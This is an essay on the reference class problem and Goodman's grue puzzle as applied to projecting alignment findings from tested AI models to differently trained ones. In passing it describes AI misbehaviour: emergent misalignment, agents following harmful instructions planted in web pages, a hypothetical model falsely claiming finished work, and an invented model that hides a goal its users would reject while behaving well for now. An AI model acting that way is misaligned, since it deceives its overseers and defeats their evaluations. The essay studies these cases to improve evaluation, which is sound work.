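# Reference Classes for Projecting Alignment Results to Differently Trained AI Models

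## What is being inferred, from which models and about which models?

A reference class is the group of cases whose observed frequency or trend someone uses to predict another case. An insurer who predicts a customer's lifespan from the records of people of the same age is using those people as the reference class. In AI alignment research, which studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, the cases are AI models. In a typical prediction, a researcher measures how often models of one design fail a test at five sizes, from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to tens of billions, and fits a line to the failure rate against size. Someone then extends the line to predict the failure rate of a much larger model, which another company built from different data using different methods.

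In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a set of open language models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On two-choice questions about common misconceptions, the share of false answers fell from 53 percent at the smallest size to 12 percent at the largest. On questions that opened with a persona stating an opinion, the share of answers matching that opinion rose from 61 to 96 percent, against a reference level of 50 percent.

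Extending a line through the first and last false-answer figures to 375 billion parameters, on a log-odds scale that keeps the result above zero, gives about 6 percent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. But 6 percent may not be a sensible forecast for that model, because its developers used different data, a different architecture and a final round of training on long tasks with tools, which the Qwen2.5 models in Canale's test never had. Canale makes no such forecast and no claim about current frontier models.

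### Terms

In such a case, the researcher measures an *alignment property*, meaning a feature of what a model tends to do or aim at, such as truthfulness, staying within instructions, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This differs from a capability, which is what the model can do, but a test can easily mix the two. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, gave no usable assistance on 90 percent of harmful web-browsing tasks, against 65 percent for the largest. *K2-Horizon* points out that the small model's apparent restraint may partly reflect an inability to use the browser.

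A *training recipe* is everything that determines how a model is made: architecture, data, objective, order and amount of training. A *training paradigm* is a broad type of recipe, and a *model family* is a group of models of different sizes from one developer with nearly the same recipe. For example, the Qwen2.5 sizes differ in architecture and in some pretraining settings. Of the six K2-Horizon models, four were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the largest on 15.1 trillion and the smallest on about 5 trillion.

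A *projection* is an inference that extends a finding from measured models (the *source models*) to an unmeasured model (the *target model*). A *scaling trend* is how a measured property changes with model size, training compute or general capability.

### Four training paradigms

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage takes most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. The objective doesn't separately reward truth or harmlessness, so repeating a false belief that is common in the text can be a good prediction. Canale ran the tests above on Qwen2.5 base models, which the developer had not yet trained into assistants, so both trends describe models at this early stage.

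*Preference training* adjusts a pretrained model to give answers that people like. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. People may prefer answers that aren't true, and earlier work that Canale reviews links sycophancy in assistants to preference data that reward agreement. The effect of RLHF also depends on model size. In the studies Canale reviews, RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters somewhat less capable and models of 13 and 52 billion more capable. Models with RLHF also became harder for testers to provoke into harmful output as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without it showed no such trend, so a projection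 from the models without RLHF to those with it would have missed the improvement.

*Reinforcement learning for reasoning* replaces human judgement with an automatic check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code the model wrote, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* calls this the dominant paradigm for improving performance after pretraining, and gives OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples. Unless the developer adds something further, the program checks only the result, not whether the model gave an honest account of how it got there.

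*Training on long agentic tasks* gives the model tools and an environment to act in. *T1* (10 September 2026) describes a model of 122 billion parameters that operated a real command line in a cloud sandbox, sometimes for 300 or more rounds of tool use on a single task. Each task's own verification program, run at the end, determined the reward. The training raised the share of tasks completed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 43.8 to 64.0 percent. The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model did something similar, training five specialist versions for work such as search and tool use and then merging their weights into one model.

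An alignment property can mean something different when a model uses tools. In chat, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing harmful requests. Working as an agent, it fully refused 58.2 percent of direct harmful requests, and 2.5 percent when the harmful instruction was in a web page or file it came across during a legitimate task. The test sets and graders differed, so subtracting one figure from another would not be meaningful. Still, the chat score alone would have been a poor guide to the agent's behavior, even though the source and target were the same model.

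These paradigms add to each other more than they replace each other, so a 2026 model has often been trained under several. The boundaries between them have also blurred. For example, the K2-Horizon developers trained the model on records of agents at work well before the final stage. The term "agentic" therefore describes the emphasis of a model's training recipe.

### Three projections

The least ambitious projection is to a larger model in the same family. Even for this, Canale asks for at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range, all trained with the same data and recipe, because otherwise it is impossible to separate the effect of size from the effect of recipe. Most of the studies in Canale's review have two to five sizes or mix several families.

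Canale's own work includes a small test of such a projection, for the number of training examples needed to reduce sycophancy to a set level. A fit on Qwen2.5 models up to 32 billion parameters predicted a modest number for the 72-billion model, but the first run at that size needed far more. Canale repeated the run twice with different random seeds, and both results fell within the predicted range, so relying on the first, noisy run alone would have meant rejecting a reasonable projection.

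Projecting to another developer's model of the same paradigm requires more assumptions, because the target differs from the sources in ways its developer may never have published. One response is to draw the source models from many developers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated settings. Across 13 models, the effect grew with model size. The correlation was 0.67, so size accounted for 45 percent of the variance, and training recipe, noise and other factors accounted for the rest. The models above 200 billion parameters drove the correlation, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved in the opposite direction.

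Other properties vary so much between developers that a pooled trend would be of little use. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and measured how often the answers collapsed into one. The rate was 28.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 1.0 percent for Mistral-7B, although both had instruction training. The models also differ in size, so the training recipe may not fully explain the gap. The paper recommends measuring each model separately. Some trends even change direction. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports an effect that emerges with size in Qwen2.5 but reverses in Llama-3-8B.

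The most ambitious projection is to a new training paradigm, where the source models may include none that were trained that way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw novel failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use. The older evaluations may have been accurate about the behaviour they covered, but a good score on them did not show what a model would do over a much longer stretch of work.

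### The form of the inference

Each of these projections can be written as what logicians call a statistical syllogism:

- A large proportion of Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So this is probably G.

A passenger boarding an aeroplane infers that the flight will probably land safely because nearly all flights do. Here flights are the reference class, F, and landing safely is the attribute, G. If 99 percent of Fs are G, and one knows nothing else relevant about a particular F, the probability that it is G is 99 percent.

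With a scaling trend, G is a position relative to the fitted line. The argument about false answers is then that nearly all models in class F have a false-answer rate close to the line, and the 375-billion-parameter model is in F, so its rate is probably close to the line, at about 6 percent.

If F is "Qwen2.5 models", seven measured models support the first premise, but the second premise is false because the target is not a Qwen2.5 model. If F is "language models built on the transformer architecture", the second premise is true, but the first now covers a vast number of models, and the evidence for it is still the same measurements of seven models from one developer. Widening the class to include the target therefore weakens the support for the first premise. Since every model fits many descriptions, it is far from obvious how wide the class should be.

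The proviso about knowing nothing else is also a problem. The passenger usually has no special information about the flight, but someone projecting an alignment result usually knows that the target model's developers trained it differently. Applying the syllogism requires an assumption about whether that difference matters to the property in question, and the syllogism cannot justify that assumption.

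### Why the matter is pressing

Developers change their training recipes faster than anyone can measure a scaling trend under one of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how much one company can change between two generations. The new models differ from DeepSeek-V3 in their attention mechanism, the connections between their layers and their optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters). After pretraining, the company now trains separate experts for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains one model to reproduce them. The series has only two sizes, and a line fits any two points perfectly, so the series alone can't be used to check a trend.

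The alignment part of the recipe also changes between models. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. Even if OpenAI's own assessment is right, so many things changed together that an outsider could not isolate the effect of model size by comparing the two models.

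A lack of suitable model families holds researchers back more than the work of testing them. The 67 registered runs in Canale's study of Qwen2.5 took only 68 hours of processor time in total. That study appeared in October 2026, but its models were released in 2024 and are all dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most recent frontier open models, as Canale notes, are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so "size" no longer has one obvious meaning.

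The K2-Horizon family comes about as close as any 2026 release to meeting the requirements for a trend, and its training data and 380 intermediate and final checkpoints are public. Four of its models share one pretraining recipe, but Canale requires at least five. Those four span a tenfold range of sizes, while Canale requires a hundredfold range. The developers also report that the later training, where they work on agentic behaviour, is the part of the recipe that differs most across model sizes.

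## Why does every model belong to many reference classes at once?

The largest K2-Horizon model is a language model, an open model, a university's product and a model trained on long tasks with tools. Each description puts it in a different group of models, and the groups may have different failure rates. Deciding which group's rate to use is a long-standing problem in philosophy, called the *reference class problem*.

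### Venn's John Smith

The English logician John Venn, whose book on probability first appeared in 1866, illustrated the problem by asking whether an imaginary man, John Smith, would live another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups. Venn saw no purely logical ground for preferring one of them, so choosing one requires something besides the statistics.

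Venn thought the problem was mild when one class lies inside another. The narrower class resembles Smith more closely, so it is the better guide as long as it has enough members to give a stable average.

The problem is worse when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and that Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Both figures can be true, and we still can't tell from them whether English consumptives mostly recover there or mostly die. Venn guessed that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his birthplace, but he admitted that this guess relied on outside knowledge.

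An insurance company can tolerate the ambiguity because it needs to be right only on average. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that in modern statistics and machine learning, purely statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone predicts many individual probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. This limit matters for alignment because a person projecting an alignment result usually cares about a single model.

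Venn also saw that the company's tables would become inaccurate once customers had read them. Consumptive English travellers would all apply as consumptives to get the cheaper rate, and their choice would change the death rate in both groups. A developer that can choose how to describe its model is similarly tempted to pick the most favourable description.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Developer D is about to release a chat model that has had long reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet tested the model for a particular failure, say, claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. Researchers have measured how common the failure is in three classes to which the model belongs:

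| Reference class | Models showing the failure |
|---|---|
| Chat models | 20% |
| Models from developer D | 5% |
| Models with long reinforcement learning | 60% |
| Models with all three features | None measured |

Nobody has figures for any two of the features together, either, and D has never before used long reinforcement learning.

The three known failure rates barely constrain the missing one, the rate for models that belong to all three classes. Suppose the known rates come from 100 chat models, 100 models from D and 50 models with long reinforcement learning. If the new model fails, the rates become 20.8, 5.9 and 60.8 percent. If it passes, they become 19.8, 5.0 and 58.8 percent. The existing record fits either result about equally well. Thorn states in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that the rates in two classes place no constraint on the rate in their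 overlap, unless one of those two rates is 0 or 100 percent.

### Reichenbach's rule

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well when classes are nested. If D had released 40 chat models with long reinforcement learning and 10 had shown the failure, a forecaster would give the next one a 25 percent chance of showing it and ignore the three broader rates.

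The rule gives no answer in the invented example because the narrowest class has no measured members and none of the three measured classes lies inside another. Reichenbach accepted this consequence and, as Thorn reports, held that in such a case one can only gather more information about the overlap. For the new model, that means testing it, which is good advice but doesn't help anyone who has to decide before the model exists.

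The rule also doesn't specify how many models are enough for "reliable" statistics. Suppose testers now find six chat models from other developers that had long reinforcement learning, and three of them fail. This class is narrower than either the chat class or the reinforcement learning class, so if six models are enough, it replaces both. But with three failures in six, a standard 95 percent interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 12 to 88 percent. Even if six models are enough, the new class still conflicts with D's 5 percent record, and neither class contains the other.

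### Salmon's rule

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who had studied under Reichenbach, proposed using the broadest *homogeneous* class. Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, defines the term as follows. Take a class A and an attribute B, and divide A by some set of properties C₁, C₂ and so on. The division is relevant if, for at least one of these properties,

P(B given A and Cᵢ) ≠ P(B given A).

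A is homogeneous with respect to B if no relevant division exists.

Salmon asked for the broadest such class so that irrelevant details wouldn't shrink the sample. For a model due on a Tuesday, Reichenbach's rule would favour the class of D's Tuesday releases if there were enough of them. Salmon's rule would divide the class by release day only if the failure rate differed by day.

By this definition, at most one of the three classes in the invented example is homogeneous. If the chat class were homogeneous, its 20 percent rate would hold in every part of it, including the part with all three features. If the class of D's models were homogeneous, the rate in that same part would be 5 percent. Both cannot be true, so at least two of the three rates are wrong for models like the new one. Venn noticed the same problem with the English and the consumptives.

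But the rule can't identify the one good class, if there is one. To know whether D's record is homogeneous, a researcher must know whether long reinforcement learning changes the failure rate among D's models, and D has never trained a model that way. We therefore know of no relevant way to divide D's record by that feature, but for Salmon that isn't enough to make the record homogeneous. To check, the researcher would need the failure rate of D's models with long reinforcement learning, which is very nearly the number they are trying to forecast.

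Lehman objected in *Statistical Explanation* that Salmon's condition cannot in general be satisfied. Salmon (1974) reports in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* that the philosopher Coffa went further, holding that the only homogeneous classes are trivial ones, such as a class in which every member has the attribute.

Dividing chat models into those that failed and those that passed is relevant but useless, so Salmon ruled out divisions that depend on already knowing the outcome. But earlier facts can also determine the outcome. If two training runs match in every detail, down to the random seed and the order of each calculation, they produce identical weights. A full enough description of the recipe would then settle how the model does on a fixed test, and the homogeneous class would shrink to copies of one model. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* also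 points out that, in practice, nobody can verify a requirement about all possible divisions with finite data and computation.

Salmon's definition is still useful for describing what a good class would be like, but other writers have looked for something easier to apply. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, proposes borrowing from model selection, the part of statistics that weighs how well a statistical model fits the data against how complicated it is. With thousands of past house sales to compare, this could be a sensible way to decide whether to group houses by street or by town when valuing one. In the invented example, there are no data on how D's methods interact with long reinforcement learning, so the procedure can't estimate that interaction. Knowing what causes the failure might help, but the cause can't be learned from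 the rates alone.

### Calculating the missing rate

Thorn thinks Reichenbach gave up too early. His method is to form pairs, taking the first member from one class and the second from the other, and to keep only the pairs whose members agree, meaning that both have the attribute or both lack it. If the rates in the two classes are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs that have the attribute is

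r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

The case of interest, paired with itself, always belongs to this new class, because it agrees with itself. Thorn argues that the new class is also more specific than either original class, so its rate should take priority. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing flats, 60 percent own cars, and among third-floor residents, 40 percent do. The formula gives a 50 percent probability that Robert owns a car.

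For D's record and long reinforcement learning, the formula gives 7.3 percent. Extending it to three classes by adding the chat class gives 1.9 percent, which is lower than the rate in any of the three. This happens because the formula's neutral point is 50 percent, so a 20 percent rate counts as evidence against failure.

Whether it should count that way depends on how common the failure is among models in general. If the general rate is also 20 percent, learning that something is a chat model is no evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a different answer. The odds of failure start at 1 to 4. D's record multiplies them by 4/19 and long reinforcement learning multiplies them by 6, giving odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 percent.

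That calculation assumes that the features are independent both among models that fail and among models that don't. The assumption is false if D's good record came from methods that stop working under long reinforcement learning. The calculation therefore requires a fact about the overlap, just as the two rules did.

### Hájek's argument that the problem is everyone's

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that all the main views of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought the problem arose only for frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency within a class.

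On the classical view, the probability of an outcome is its share of the equally possible cases, which depends on how one divides up the cases. Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. On logical views, probability measures how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and it depends on the choice of language and evidence. On propensity views, probability is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce a result, and a training run belongs to many types of set-up.

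Subjectivists treat probabilities as degrees of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, the reference class problem disappears, but one person may then give the new model a 2 percent chance of failure and another 90 percent without either being mistaken. Hájek thinks this leaves it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. If subjectivists also require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which reference class those frequencies should come from. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling the probabilities credences doesn't help, because the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain them.

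Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually derive it from unconditional probabilities, defining the probability of A given B as the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. But the chance of heads given that someone tosses a fair coin is one half, even if nobody can say how likely anyone is to toss it. Similarly, the probability of failure is 20 percent given that a model is a chat model, 5 percent given that it comes from D and 60 percent given long reinforcement learning. These statements don't conflict, and on this view there is no further fact about *the* probability of failure.

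This deals with what Hájek calls the metaphysical problem of what the probability really is. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains, because someone deciding whether to release the model still has to act on one of these numbers. In the invented example, nobody has measured the probability given everything one knows about the model, which would be the natural one to use.

### A real attempt: classes for AI catastrophe

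Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find priors, or starting probabilities, for superhuman artificial general intelligence causing human extinction by 2070. No such event has happened, so he looked for broader classes it might belong to. He used five to estimate the chance of extinction and a sixth, governments and corporations, only to estimate what share of resources AI might control. For each class he collected several measures, adjusted them to a fifty-year period where he could, and took weighted means.

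| Reference class | Lowest measure | Highest measure | Weighted arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Harm from AI systems to date | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | Nearly 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% |

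Even within a single row, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which gives 50 percent if humans are the only relevant intelligent species. Freitas-Groff also considered great apes and primates as the class of intelligent species. As far as he knew, no other great ape had caused such extinctions, so he divided the 50 percent by the eight great ape species and got 6.25 percent. Dividing by 450 primate species gave 0.11 percent. Counting genera of large animals instead of species raised the first figure to 67 percent.

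No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimated risk depends on a mathematical prior and on how many past inventions count as having seemed threatening. With the prior that Freitas-Groff used, ten such inventions would give a 4.5 percent chance that the next one causes extinction, and a hundred would give 0.5 percent. He acknowledges that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective.

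*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives priors for extinction ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the reference classes are interpreted and combined. Its author called the work rough, encouraged readers to adjust the numbers, and said in the comments that his own final probabilities were higher. The figures are three years old and were never a finished forecast, but they show how widely one careful person's answers can vary when only the choice and handling of classes changes.

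Freitas-Groff wrote that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that such exercises at least show which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. He was answering the complaint that they become "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Here, a high number depends heavily on the comparison with humans' effect on other animals. Showing that dependence is a good reason to publish the whole table, though it doesn't settle how much the comparison should count.

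### Would averaging solve it?

One option is to average the forecasts from several reference classes instead of choosing one class. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the error of the average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, so averaging is expected to do at least as well as picking a class at random.

It doesn't follow that averaging is better than picking one class for a good reason, and the average depends on which classes are included and how they are weighted. In the invented example, equal weights give 28 percent. Giving D's record 80 percent of the weight and the other two classes 10 percent each gives 12 percent, while giving the 80 percent to long reinforcement learning instead gives about 50 percent. Adding a fourth class, models trained to use tools, which has nearly the same members as the reinforcement learning class and the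 same 60 percent rate, raises the equal-weight average to 36 percent without any new evidence.

Freitas-Groff saw this last difficulty and gave redundant classes less weight. He otherwise started from equal weights and changed them where he found the intuitive case strong enough, giving the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species and then to known extinction threats. A reader in the forum discussion suggested adding the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff thought the rate for that class was too unclear to include, but because it seemed roughly similar to the rate for species in general, he had put more weight on the general class. That decision is reasonable, but it's the same kind of judgement as choosing a class.

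The result also depends on the type of average. Over fifty years, his weighted arithmetic mean across the classes was 3.75 percent, more than a hundred times his weighted geometric mean of 0.03 percent, because very small values pull a geometric mean down much further. Both means used the same underlying measures, apart from a standard adjustment to zeros and ones.

A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the rates it combines. If D's safeguards break down under long reinforcement learning and make the failure more common than usual, the new model's true risk could be 80 percent, but no weighting of 5, 20 and 60 percent can exceed 60. Even if the true risk is within the range, putting 80 percent of the weight on D's record amounts to claiming that who trained the model matters much more to this failure than how they trained it. That claim needs evidence beyond the three rates.

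## What makes a description fit to be projected to new cases?

A statistical syllogism requires choosing an attribute, G, as well as a reference class, F. Even when the class is well chosen, the same observations usually fit many attributes that imply different predictions about the next case. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman demonstrated this in the 1940s and 1950s with a puzzle he called the *new riddle of induction*.

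### Grue

Only some observations support a generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives an example of each kind. Observing that a piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but observing that a man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the one about copper is any good.

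Goodman's own example concerns emeralds. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined before some time t, say midnight tonight, was green. Goodman invented the word *grue*, which applies to an object if

- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

A green emerald that a gemmologist examined yesterday is grue, and so is a blue one that she first examines tomorrow. No emerald has to change colour. If her notebook lists 1,000 green emeralds, it also lists 1,000 grue ones, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every entry equally well. But for an emerald that she first examines tomorrow, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Hypotheses using similar made-up terms would predict red or yellow.

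Examining more emeralds before midnight doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them change only when one makes the evidence more probable than the other does. Here each hypothesis gives every notebook entry a probability of 1, so someone who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of green still has 99 to 1 after 1,000 emeralds.

A rule against dates in definitions can't separate good predicates like "green" from bad ones like "grue", because whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the language starts with. Goodman showed this with a partner word, *bleen*, for objects that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" needs a date. An object is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and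 bleen. Speakers of that language could call "green" artificial for the same reason that English speakers call "grue" artificial.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's solution relies on which predicates people have projected in the past. They have projected "green" many times and "grue" almost never, so "green" is better *entrenched*. If two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

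Under Goodman's full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it has supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if better entrenched hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it. If two conflicting hypotheses both have good records and neither overrides the other, both are *nonprojectible*. A predicate's entrenchment includes past projections of any other word that applies to exactly the same things, and a predicate can inherit some entrenchment from one it derives from.

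Goodman's account describes how people choose predicates. He agreed with David Hume that nobody could guarantee those choices will turn out well. Other philosophers, including W. V. Quine and Richard Boyd, looked to natural kinds rather than the history of language to explain why some predicates can be projected and others can't.

Entrenchment helps least when the terms are new. People have projected "green" for thousands of years, but researchers have applied "aligned" to AI systems, and "language model" to anything like today's systems, for only about a decade. In that time, developers often changed their training methods before anyone checked whether a projection held. "Safe" is a much older word, but its record comes from things like bridges and medicines, and it isn't obvious that this record carries over to a model that passes a refusal test. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*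 (Reynolds, 2026) describes entrenchment as a history of *successful* projection. By that stricter standard, the terms used in alignment are even less entrenched.

### Safe and safe*

The same construction works for AI models. Suppose researchers have measured 30 models, all made by pretraining followed by preference training, and all 30 were safe by some agreed standard. Call those recipes "sampled", and fix the list as of today. A model is *safe\** if

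- its developer used a sampled recipe and it is safe, or
- its developer used an unsampled recipe and it is unsafe.

All 30 models are both safe and safe\*. The two descriptions give the same prediction for the next model made by a sampled recipe. But for a model that has had long reinforcement learning, which is not on the list, projecting "safe" predicts a safe model and projecting "safe\*" predicts an unsafe one. Measuring 300 more models made by the sampled recipes would not change the odds between the two descriptions.

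Entrenchment favours "safe", since nobody has ever projected "safe\*". With emeralds, most people would accept that answer, because they also know that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether or when anyone looks at it.

A training recipe causally affects what a model does because it determines the model's weights. The label "sampled" is only a fact about researchers, much like a date of examination, but one can replace it with the recipes it covers. The rival hypothesis is then that models with preference training alone are safe and models with long reinforcement learning are not. This is an ordinary causal claim, and it could be true. Canale's review describes a milder case of this kind, in which improvement with size appeared only in models with RLHF.

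Descriptions with a switch in them are sometimes correct in other sciences too. Water contracts as it cools to about 4 °C, then expands as it cools further. Someone who had measured it only between 10 and 90 °C would have seen it contract on cooling every time, and would have been wrong to expect the same near freezing.

None of this makes "safe\*" likely. It is an extreme hypothesis, on which every unsampled recipe produces unsafe models. There are countless milder ones, such as "safe under the old recipes and safe half the time under the new". But its oddness isn't a good reason to reject it. Anyone who considers it unlikely needs a reason based on knowledge of how the recipes work.

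### Jackson's condition

The philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a test in "Grue" (1975) that requires this kind of knowledge. Suppose all the observed Fs are G and also share another feature, H. Before concluding that Fs without H are also G, one should ask whether the observed Fs would still have been G if they had lacked H.

For example, someone who has seen lobsters only on plates has seen only red ones. Those lobsters wouldn't have been red if nobody had cooked them, so they are no evidence that lobsters in the sea are red. With emeralds, the shared feature is that someone has examined them. A green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so projecting "green" passes the test. The same emerald is also grue, but projecting "grue" fails the test because, if nobody had examined the emerald, it would have been green and unexamined, and so not grue.

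For the 30 models, the result of the test depends on whether they would still have been safe if their developers had trained them with long reinforcement learning instead. If so, the evidence supports projecting "safe". If not, the models would have been safe\* under either kind of training, and the evidence supports projecting "safe\*". Someone who doesn't know which is true can't use the test to support either prediction.

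The question is harder to interpret for models than for emeralds. An emerald exists before anyone examines it, but a training recipe creates the model, so it is unclear what would count as "the same model" under a different recipe. One sensible reading is to compare models that start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and differ only in their later training.

On that reading, researchers can sometimes find the answer by experiment. They could take 20 checkpoints, finish training one copy of each with the old recipe and another with long reinforcement learning, and test both. Suppose all 20 copies trained with the old recipe are safe. If 19 of the other copies are safe too, the result supports "safe". If only 2 are, it supports "safe\*". If 11 are, neither description is right, and researchers need to estimate a separate rate for the new recipe. They could start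 with the public checkpoints of the K2-Horizon models. But the new recipe would then be part of the sample, at least for small models, and the target model might be a hundred times larger.

Without an experiment, predicting how the sampled models would have behaved under the other recipe requires knowing why they were safe. If the smallest K2-Horizon model seemed restrained partly because it couldn't operate the browser, training it to browse well would have removed some of that apparent safety. Another model may refuse because preference training rewarded refusal. Its behavior under the other recipe would then depend on whether the later training preserved that habit and whether it added new ways to fail that the refusals don't cover.

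### Objections to Jackson

*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren 2021) defends theories like Jackson's against Adina Roskies's 2008 objection that they assume what they are meant to prove. A believer in grue can hold that an observed green emerald would have been blue if nobody had observed it. On that view "grue" passes the test and "green" fails, and Roskies argued that any attempt to show otherwise begs the question.

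Warren replies that the believer in grue now disagrees with everyone else about physics. Our general theory of the natural world implies that observing stones doesn't affect their colour. We have that theory because it explains a great deal, not because of any argument about grue, so we can fairly rely on it when judging a newly invented predicate.

This seems a good reply about emeralds, but it is much weaker for models, because we have no comparably well-supported theory of how changing the training recipe affects what a model tends to do. Competent researchers can disagree about whether long reinforcement learning would have made the 30 models unsafe without holding bizarre views about physics. For alignment, then, Roskies's complaint is more a description of missing knowledge than a sceptical puzzle.

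Christopher Dorst raised a different objection. On the usual theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in all the situations with A that are most similar to the actual one. Dorst argued that someone who thinks in terms of grue would judge similarity differently, and so would accept the opposite conditionals. Warren answers that this person has changed the meaning of "similar" and "would", so the dispute is only verbal.

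With models, even people who use the words in the same way can judge similarity differently. "Trained the other way" might mean adding a week of reinforcement learning after the usual safety training, or several months of reinforcement learning with the safety data removed. The same model could be safe in one case and unsafe in the other, so anyone who applies Jackson's test has to specify the alternative training recipe.

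Jackson's condition is also demanding because it requires people to *know* the relevant conditionals, though later versions require less. Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, considers Jackson's use of the condition unsuccessful and builds a nearly identical condition into the definition of evidence. On this definition, a green emerald counts as significant evidence only if one accepts that it would have been green even if it had not been examined. One can't consistently accept both this and that it would have been blue, so the same stones can't confirm both hypotheses. Schramm allows that evidence sometimes confirms a grue-like hypothesis.

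Samir Okasha also makes the inference depend on what a person believes. If a developer believes that reinforcement learning preserves safety and a critic believes that it destroys safety, the developer can project "safe" and the critic "safe\*" with equal justification. Peter Godfrey-Smith's version requires only that the conditional be true, whether or not anyone knows it. At most one of them would then be right to draw their conclusion, but this wouldn't help them find out which.

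### The property matters too

A test result fits several descriptions of what the researchers measured, though the example so far has treated "safe" as a single property. Reynolds considers a model that does well on legal questions. It might be using general legal reasoning, answering legal questions from supplied text, or recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions can fit every scored item, and more questions of the original type may never show which is correct. They lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding and comparing current sources.

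The same is true of "refuses this prompt set", "is harmless" and "has good aims". If the 30 models refused every harmful prompt and did nothing harmful in any other test, all three descriptions fit the record. The new models in this table are invented:

| New model | Refuses this prompt set | Is harmless | Has good aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the wording of these prompts, but helps if a user rewords them | Yes | No | Probably not |
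| Pursues a goal its users would reject, but good behaviour serves that goal for now | Yes | Yes, so far | No |
| Tries to do what its user wants, but deletes the wrong files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps with a few prompts in the set that only sound harmful | No | Yes | Yes |

The description "has good aims" would predict the most, since good aims would explain a model's behaviour in many settings, including untested ones. It is also the hardest of the three to establish. "Refuses this prompt set" is easy to show but predicts little about a model that works for hours with tools. A researcher who measures refusals and reports harmlessness needs evidence that the first indicates the second, even if the new model has the same recipe as the old ones.

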